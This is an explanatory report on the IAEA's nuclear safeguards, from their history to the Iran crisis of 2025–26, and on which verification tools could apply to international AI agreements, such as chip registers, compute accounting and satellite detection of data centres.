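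Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked the plan in the Security Council, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch's position on the veto ruined a real chance of agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 to build a bomb, so he may have been unwilling to accept any version of the plan.

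President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more limited agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium to the agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming but would not control their weapons. This made the agency much less useful for disarmament than Baruch's authority would have been, but it also made it possible for the Soviet Union to join.

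Governments approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. The text, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, could take effect only after 18 states ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five were among the countries that knew most about nuclear technology.

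The Statute requires the IAEA to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need, and to anyone who works with the safeguarded material. These rights applied only to the agency's own projects and to cases where states asked for safeguards. A country that built a reactor by itself, with its own uranium, did not have to admit inspectors unless it had asked for safeguards.

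### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed most of this gap. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty promises never to acquire them and accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. In return, it keeps the right to develop civilian nuclear technology and can expect help from more advanced countries. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but many other members complain that they have not kept that promise.

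The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. It does not require them to accept the same safeguards as everyone else, because inspectors check whether material goes into weapons, and these five states may lawfully use it for that. Equal safeguards were also politically impossible, since none of the five would have signed a treaty that opened its weapons plants to foreigners.

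In the 1960s industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American or British ones. To reassure them, the United States and Britain voluntarily offered to open civilian plants to inspection, and the other three later did the same. Under these agreements the IAEA chooses which of the offered facilities to inspect, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to figures compiled by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Worldwide, it covers more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. An AI agency built the same way would inspect very little in the United States and China.

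India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. The IAEA inspects particular facilities in each country under agreements that do not cover their weapons programmes.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under such an agreement, the government first declares its nuclear material and sends the IAEA the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the design with the building, partly to find places where someone could remove material unseen. The original rules normally required a government to submit the design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the government decides to build or authorises construction, which gives inspectors years of warning.

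The operator then keeps accounts for the material much as a bank does for money. At the end of each period, inspectors compare what should be in the plant with what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 400 kg. It should have 1,100 kg left. If careful measurement finds only 1,098 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

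Measurement error matters most in very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it with a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg. Using only the yearly accounts, an inspector who accepts no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least 3.3 times the standard error. That is about 264 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors at such plants therefore draw up balances far more often than once a year, and they never depend on accounts alone.

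The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between inspectors' visits. A seal on a container shows the inspector if someone has opened it, but does not prevent them from doing so. Cameras record movements in storage halls and around reactors, and some transmit their data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

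IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and compare the results with the operator's records. Some inspections are scheduled and others come at short notice. The state can send an escort, provided this does not delay the inspectors. The state also has a say in who comes, because the IAEA consults each government before assigning inspectors. Iran used this power in September 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

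Governments worried about industrial secrets from the start, and the Statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. Safeguards also reduce the risk by focusing on nuclear material, so an inspector can establish how much uranium enters and leaves an enrichment plant without learning everything about how its centrifuges work.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can analyse particles too small to see. Uranium dust is hard to remove completely, and its composition shows how enriched it is. In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process. The method can show that something unusual happened, but often cannot establish how much material was involved or what anyone intended.

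### From the evidence to the Security Council

Analysts in Vienna combine the inspectors' results with satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and information from governments. The IAEA publishes a conclusion about each group of states once a year. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.

The Board has 35 members. Under the Statute, the outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, which in practice fill 13 seats, and the yearly conference of all member states elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most matters. Unlike on the Security Council, no country can veto a finding against itself or its allies.

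When the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the breach. The Statute also requires the Board to report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, but sets no deadline, so diplomats can spend months or years deciding whether to report it. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment back, and the conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. None of these penalties is likely to stop a government that badly wants a bomb. Sanctions and other heavy measures must come from the Security Council or individual states.

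### How much material, and how fast

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This amount allows for material lost in processing. The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon it aims to detect that a significant quantity is missing. It allows more time for material that would need more work before it could be used in a weapon.

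| Material | Significant quantity | Standard timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, with 20% or more uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The figure for uranium counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. Newspapers use this calculation when they say Iran had enough uranium for ten bombs, which assumes that Iran would enrich it further.

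Critics consider the quantities too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could probably use less today. Lower figures would require more frequent inspections and more precise measurements, which the agency would struggle to afford. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and verification takes more than a third of that. The agency carries out nearly 3,000 field verifications a year across 1,400 sites, an average of about two per site, though sensitive plants receive many more.

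### What the IAEA can vouch for

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and reached conclusions about 179 of them. How much it could confirm depended on its access. Its safeguards statement for 2025 divides most states with comprehensive agreements into four groups.

| States | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|
| 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use; evaluation of possible undeclared work continues |
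| 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| 11 | No conclusion |

The first two groups have accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, while the third has not. The last group consists of states with little or no nuclear material that still use an old exemption from most inspections. The IAEA has decided that it can no longer vouch for these states, though few people suspect them of wrongdoing.

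The conclusion for the second and third groups is much weaker than it sounds, because it covers only what a government has put on its list, and a secret plant would not be on it. In Iraq, inspectors learned how much this could matter.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb, both elsewhere on the site and in other parts of the country. The inspectors lacked the information and routine access to find this work. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its government also planned to seize the safeguarded fuel from its research reactors and make a weapon from it between two inspections.

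A US-led coalition defeated Iraq before the plan succeeded. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air when inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a base. The inspectors still uncovered the programme and oversaw the destruction of most of it over the following years.

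The IAEA had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct without checking that it was complete. To fix this, the Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. By the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force. The 44 states without one include some of the countries where the IAEA would most like to use it.

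Inspectors can also be right and fail to influence events, as happened in Iraq in 2003. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search afterwards supported his finding.

### North Korea

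North Korea's case shows how well the agency can detect a breach when it has access. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993, less than a year after it had begun work in the country, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites.

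North Korea refused and announced it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. China opposed sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal instead, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

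The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared in January 2003 that it had left the NPT, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea did not disarm. The IAEA still has no inspectors there and drew no conclusion about the country for 2025. The agency stays ready to return, which *Safeguards in 2025* lists as one of the agency's safeguards objectives.

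The NPT allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state can therefore acquire nuclear technology under inspection as a member, then leave with the knowledge and sometimes the equipment.

### Syria

The IAEA did not discover what Syria was building at Dair Alzour. Israel bombed the site in September 2007, and the agency learned only in April 2008, from American intelligence, that it had probably contained a reactor. Syria had cleared the rubble by the time it let inspectors visit, but their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria had no Additional Protocol and refused further access.

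In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed action and the Council took none.

The matter stayed open until the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors work, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's conference in September 2026 that they had resolved the outstanding issues, as *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reported. He presented the result as proof that the agency can move problems "from the column of concerning issues to the column of normalcy", according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). The inspectors were able to settle the facts only after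 Assad's overthrow gave them access.

### Iran before the war

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two large nuclear sites in Iran that the government had not declared. Inspectors then documented nearly two decades of concealed work. From December 2003 Iran applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, but it stopped in February 2006, when the Board referred its case to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, several of which imposed sanctions, and neither Russia nor China vetoed any of them.

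Those sanctions helped produce the nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67% and accept unusually thorough inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. The limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from enough material for one bomb. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, so inspectors could no longer monitor the workshops that make centrifuges.

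Inspectors could still measure the uranium that Iran openly enriched to 60%, and by June 2025 they had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg. The IAEA was also still investigating traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. In 2025 it concluded that three of these places had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, according to Director General Rafael Grossi's published statement to the Board.

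On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate with this investigation amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

### Iran after the bombing

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in early July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board demanded details of Iran's uranium stock, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

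The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and field inspections stopped completely. Inspectors have since been able to visit only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency cannot report the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It also does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is, because the June 2025 attacks forced inspectors to cancel their first visit. Satellite images showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they do not show what the lorries were carrying.

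On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight states abstained. The last of the 35 members could not vote because it owed the agency money, according to Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the Board needed this second resolution because it had found a breach in June 2025 without referring it.

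Iran's government said it had refused access because of the American and Israeli attacks, and called the resolution "fundamentally irrelevant", according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The argument has some force on access, since the IAEA itself has called the situation unprecedented and had to evacuate its staff. But the attacks do not explain the Board's original finding, which came before them and concerned much older questions.

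The referral is unlikely to lead to new sanctions because Russia and China can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Grossi asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In a report of 13 November he took a softer approach, suggesting "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. In the same report, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

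Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. By then the IAEA had been unable to track the most sensitive part of Iran's uranium stock for about 17 months. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb within one month, as it had reminded Iran soon after the first attacks (IAEA, 2025).

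The bombing may also make other governments more reluctant to admit inspectors. Iran had declared the main sites that Israel and the United States attacked, and inspectors had visited them regularly. A government could conclude that openness had not protected Iran, even if it does not believe that anyone leaked the inspectors' information.

### Failing to detect and failing to enforce

People often call these cases failures of the IAEA, but they went wrong at different points.

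| Case | How the breach came to light | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after a war | Forced Iraq to dismantle the programme |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | The IAEA's own samples, with American satellite images | Made a deal that later collapsed; imposed sanctions after the first bomb test |
| Syria, 2007–11 | Israeli bombing and American intelligence | Nothing in the Security Council |
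| Iran, 2002–15 | An exile group, then inspectors | Imposed sanctions and negotiated a deal |
| Iran, 2018–26 | Inspectors, who measured the growing stock | Abandoned the deal, restored sanctions and bombed the sites |

The agency failed to detect secret nuclear work in Iraq, Syria, Libya and, for many years, Iran. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. In each case, inspectors were watching declared sites while the important work happened elsewhere. The Additional Protocol can reduce this problem by giving the agency better information and wider access in states that accept it.

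Enforcement failed with North Korea in 1993 and Iran after 2018. Inspectors reported accurately and in time, but other governments could not agree on a response or chose one that made matters worse, so more cameras would not have helped. The Security Council acted firmly against Iran between 2006 and 2010, when its five permanent members broadly agreed, but has been unable to do so since they fell out.

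Enforcement can also make violations harder to detect. The airstrikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of attempts to rebuild them. But since the strikes, inspectors have lost the almost exact count they had of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

### What Wasil and Brundage conclude for AI

Two AI policy researchers have used this record to test the idea of an "IAEA for AI", and both support international verification. One of them, Akash Wasil of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, compared the IAEA with its chemical weapons counterpart. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), he argued that trusted inspectors give governments facts they could not easily establish otherwise, but that enforcement depends on the great powers. If one of them changes its mind or protects an ally, the inspectors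 can do nothing about it. His main example was the American withdrawal from the Iran deal.

Wasil wrote before the bombing that the deal had not fully dissolved. It has since ended, which supports his point about the great powers more strongly than his own account did. He also thought it unrealistic to expect steady compliance, so he argued that an AI agreement should delay advanced AI temporarily, to give researchers time to learn how to control it, perhaps in a joint international laboratory. He suggested the delay might last 10, 30 or 50 years.

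The nuclear record suggests that a deal with a determined rival might not last even ten years. North Korea's freeze lasted eight years, and Iran kept to the main limits of its deal for about three and a half. The NPT has lasted more than half a century, but most of its members were not trying to build a bomb.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* after the attacks on Iran had begun. He said an AI agency would need access to large data centres and to the supply of chips, and enough credibility that nearly everyone accepted its findings. The IAEA largely had comparable access and credibility in Iran, he argued, yet "bombs are still falling". Even an agency that establishes the facts cannot tell governments what to do when a country decides that breaking the rules will make it safer.

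His second argument is about what he calls the last mile. Inspectors can measure a large enrichment programme, but they can hardly observe a decision to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. He expected AI to present similar difficulties. An agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars. Tracking the top thousand would be much harder, and the agency might never notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

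Brundage was also concerned about breakout time, the period between deciding to build a weapon and having one. A breakout time of a year gives diplomats a chance to respond. He suggested that for some important changes to an AI system, the period could be hours, minutes or even seconds, although he stressed that nobody knows. If he is right, an agency that reported to a board every three months, as the IAEA does on Iran, would be far too slow. He hoped that AI systems might help with auditing, provided that people could trust them.

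He remained in favour of the idea, partly because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips and another, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines used to produce them. He contrasted these two companies with the nine nuclear powers. The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets the suppliers of one technology against the owners of another, but his point about the narrow supply of chips does not depend on it. He also thought it plausible that the Iran deal would have prevented the war if it had survived. On that view, the deal failed because of the politics around it, even though the inspections worked.

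### The case that the IAEA has succeeded

Defenders of the nuclear model reply that famous crises give a distorted picture of its record. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Foreign inspectors work inside some of the most sensitive plants in the world, and nearly every government accepts this as normal. This practice did not exist in 1946, and few people then would have expected the Soviet Union and the United States to help create it.

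Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for the small number of nuclear states. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan reduced their need for a bomb, and supplier countries restricted exports of the most dangerous equipment. Most states never wanted nuclear weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that safeguards deter anyone.

Safeguards can be useful even when nobody intends to cheat, because they let a government prove its good intentions to its neighbours. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued secret nuclear work, opened their facilities to each other and to the IAEA in the early 1990s. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and gave inspectors access to its sites and records. The inspectors found no evidence that it had kept anything back. All three governments had already decided to change course, and the IAEA's inspections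 made those decisions believable.

That depends on the inspectors' reputation for neutrality, which both sides in current wars are testing. Iran's mission in Vienna has accused the IAEA of politically influenced reporting. In September 2026 the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, demanded that the agency name those responsible for attacks on nuclear plants instead of only recording the attacks. If the agency assigned blame whenever one member asked, it would soon lose access to another member's sites.

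The IAEA's powers also grew over time. In 1957 it could inspect only what states invited it to see. The NPT extended its work to all the peaceful nuclear material of most countries, and the discoveries in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol. Founders of an AI agency could likewise begin with modest powers and add to them later. But the first of these expansions required a new treaty, and it took a war to expose the need for the second. IAEA inspectors also had an advantage throughout, because plutonium and enriched uranium are rare, difficult to make and possible to weigh.

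## Which nuclear safeguards could be applied to AI

No country can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors who can account for those materials have done most of their job. AI inspectors would also need something to account for, which could be the chips used to train models, the data centres that house the chips, the training runs, the finished models, or their capabilities.

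### What would take the place of uranium

Advanced AI chips are the closest match to nuclear material, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. It cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. An agency with access to manufacturers' sales records could probably trace more.

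Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts of power, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold 15% of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large sites.

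A training run leaves no object behind except the model, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the run from records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one method, compute accounting. The operator of a data centre declares what its chips have been doing, and inspectors rerun part of that work to check the declaration. They then compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in the same period. If the remaining capacity is too small for a large training run, nobody can have carried one out there.

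Accounting for training compute resembles the balance that nuclear inspectors draw up for a fuel plant, but the errors can be much larger. A 50% discrepancy at a plutonium plant would cause an international crisis, but one can arise in AI training because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

A finished model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can check whether two files are identical, but can't tell from one copy how many others exist.

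Governments worry most about capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and these have no natural unit of measurement. Testers can count the tasks a model completes, but a different set of tasks may give a different result.

The things that are easiest to count therefore reveal the least about danger. Uranium's composition directly shows how close it is to weapons use, but a hall of 10,000 chips looks much the same whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model.

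### Krawec's study of 24 IAEA tools

Most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" compare whole institutions, but *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The paper takes no position on whether an IAEA for AI should exist.

She grouped the tools by the source of their information: reports by the state, the IAEA's own work in the field, and other sources such as news and trade data. For each tool, she looked for one counterpart in model development and another in computing power. She then considered how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would require countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She rated how feasible each would be instead of sorting the tools into those that transfer and those that do not.

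Krawec rated a database of public information about AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. It could collect model announcements, patents, research papers and shipping data on chips. The IAEA's Open Source Information System already does this for nuclear technology. It searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts, who each follow a group of countries, then confirm or discard the items.

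**Voluntary reports have medium feasibility.** States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore, and report more often than once a year. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add incident reports, the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and news of outside audits. This depends on the companies' willingness, though Krawec suggested that the threat of legislation might encourage them.

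Nuclear facilities must give the IAEA a complete, itemised list of their material, including its type, quantity, form and location. A data centre could submit a confidential list of its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considered the idea sound but not feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

These ratings describe how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how much cheating it would uncover. The inventory would probably uncover the most. A public database would miss a secret training run that nobody had written about, but inspectors would notice a missing rack of chips when they compared the inventory with the building. Chips are easy to count, and the inventory is rated low because the agency that would collect the lists does not exist. The low rating is therefore not a reason against creating one.

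Krawec also recommended combining several sources of information, as the IAEA does. A company's voluntary report becomes more useful when inspectors can compare it with satellite images and shipping records, even if none would be convincing alone.

### Safeguard by safeguard

The next table compares the main nuclear safeguards with possible AI counterparts. It covers only technical usefulness and assumes that states have agreed to inspections. That is a large assumption because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, an AI agency would depend on states' consent, just as the IAEA does.

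| Nuclear safeguard | Counterpart for AI | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of news, trade data and satellite images | The same sources, applied to models, chips and data centres | Well, for large sites |
| Voluntary reports | Reports on incidents, tests and computing use | Well, if companies cooperate |
| Designs of facilities, submitted in advance | Plans for data centres | Well, because large sites take a long time to build |
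| Accounts of nuclear material | A register of chips, plus compute accounting | Partly: chips are easy to count, but their use is not |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on server racks and cameras in the halls | Partly: they show whether anyone moved the chips, not what the chips did |
| Short-notice inspections | Visits to data centres | Partly: inspectors also need records of past use |
| Measurement of enrichment | Tests of a model's capabilities | Poorly: a test can miss an ability |
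| Swipe samples | None | Not at all |

Inspectors could not use swipe sampling on AI, which is a serious loss because the method revealed particles of uranium enriched to 83.7% in Iran. A training run leaves no physical residue, and once an operator deletes the records, the chips ordinarily hold no trace of past work. Because inspectors could seldom discover unrecorded work afterwards, many technical proposals for AI rely on continuous monitoring.

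### A worked example

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without an outside safety test, and a company decides to do so in secret. Each of its chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the combined speed of 16 H100s at 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The company achieves only 40% of its chips' full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

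10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The company could therefore finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, the site would need about 29 megawatts, and satellites would probably detect it.

Now suppose that better training methods reduce the computing needed for the same capability threefold each year.

| | At the start | One year later | Two years later |
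|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips for a 100-day run | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| Days needed with 29,000 chips | 100 | 33 | 11 |

After a year the site would be just below the size that satellites can reliably detect, and after two years far below it. The run would also use only about a ninth of the permitted operations, so it would no longer break the rule. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring more companies and buildings under inspection every year.

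Unlike a computing threshold for AI, the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium can stay fixed at 8 kg, because the physics of a chain reaction prevents engineers from reducing the amount needed for a bomb threefold every year.

The timing of inspections would have to change too. An inspector who came every 30 days would visit at least three times during a 100-day run. Two years later, the same 29,000 chips could finish the work in 11 days, between two visits. In 1990, Iraq planned to exploit a similar gap between inspections. Monthly visits to a large data centre would be little use unless equipment recorded the chips' activity in between.

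### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, reviewed eight detailed proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They divided the work into three tasks:

- making sure that monitored data centres keep the rules
- making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

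According to the analysis, finding hidden chips would become impractical first as the computing needed for a violation fell. Chips already monitored stay monitored however little computing a violation needs, and an agency can follow new chips from the factory. But a hidden site with 3,200 chips is much harder to find than one with 29,000, because it uses less power, employs fewer people and could be in many more buildings. The eight proposals nevertheless focus more on sites already under control than on following new chips or finding hidden ones. The analysis considers only technical feasibility, so political obstacles might block the technically easier tasks first.

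Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Even 200,000 would be enough for about 60 of the 3,200-chip runs at once, if someone could gather them in suitable buildings. Smuggling adds to the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. If each cost $30,000, that would be more than 5,000 chips.

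Finding unregistered chips could become easier after an agreement took effect. If every new chip were registered, inspectors would only have to search for those sold earlier, which would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Each year that governments wait adds more unregistered chips.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

The threefold yearly improvement in the example is close to several estimates for large models. The tenfold fall every two years that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023 is about 3.2-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the example would need about 4,000 chips after two years instead of 3,200, and satellites would probably still miss them.

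Experiments in the same study suggest that the rate depends heavily on the scale of the training run. For very small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over ten years may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. If that rate applied to the example, the company would still need about 16,000 chips after two years. But such runs are ten billion times smaller than the one in the example, so they are a poor guide to it.

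Progress also came in jumps. Replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, which today's language models use, accounted for 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. An agency that lowered its limit by a fixed percentage every year could therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly far too lenient.

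*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks this more directly by looking for newer models that match an older model's capabilities with less training compute. An agency could do the same each year and set its limit from the results, if companies disclosed how much compute they used.

Chips are also getting faster. If their speed doubled in two years, the company would need only about 1,600 of them. Counting operations instead of chips would account for faster chips, but not for better training methods.

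### The Chatham House critique

Afina and Lewis (2023) made the best-known technical case against copying the IAEA in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a British research institute, a few weeks after Altman and Guterres had spoken in favour of the idea. They argued that a state cannot build nuclear weapons without special materials, and that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of these. AI is software with countless ordinary uses, so they thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially as developers release more of it openly. They concluded that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

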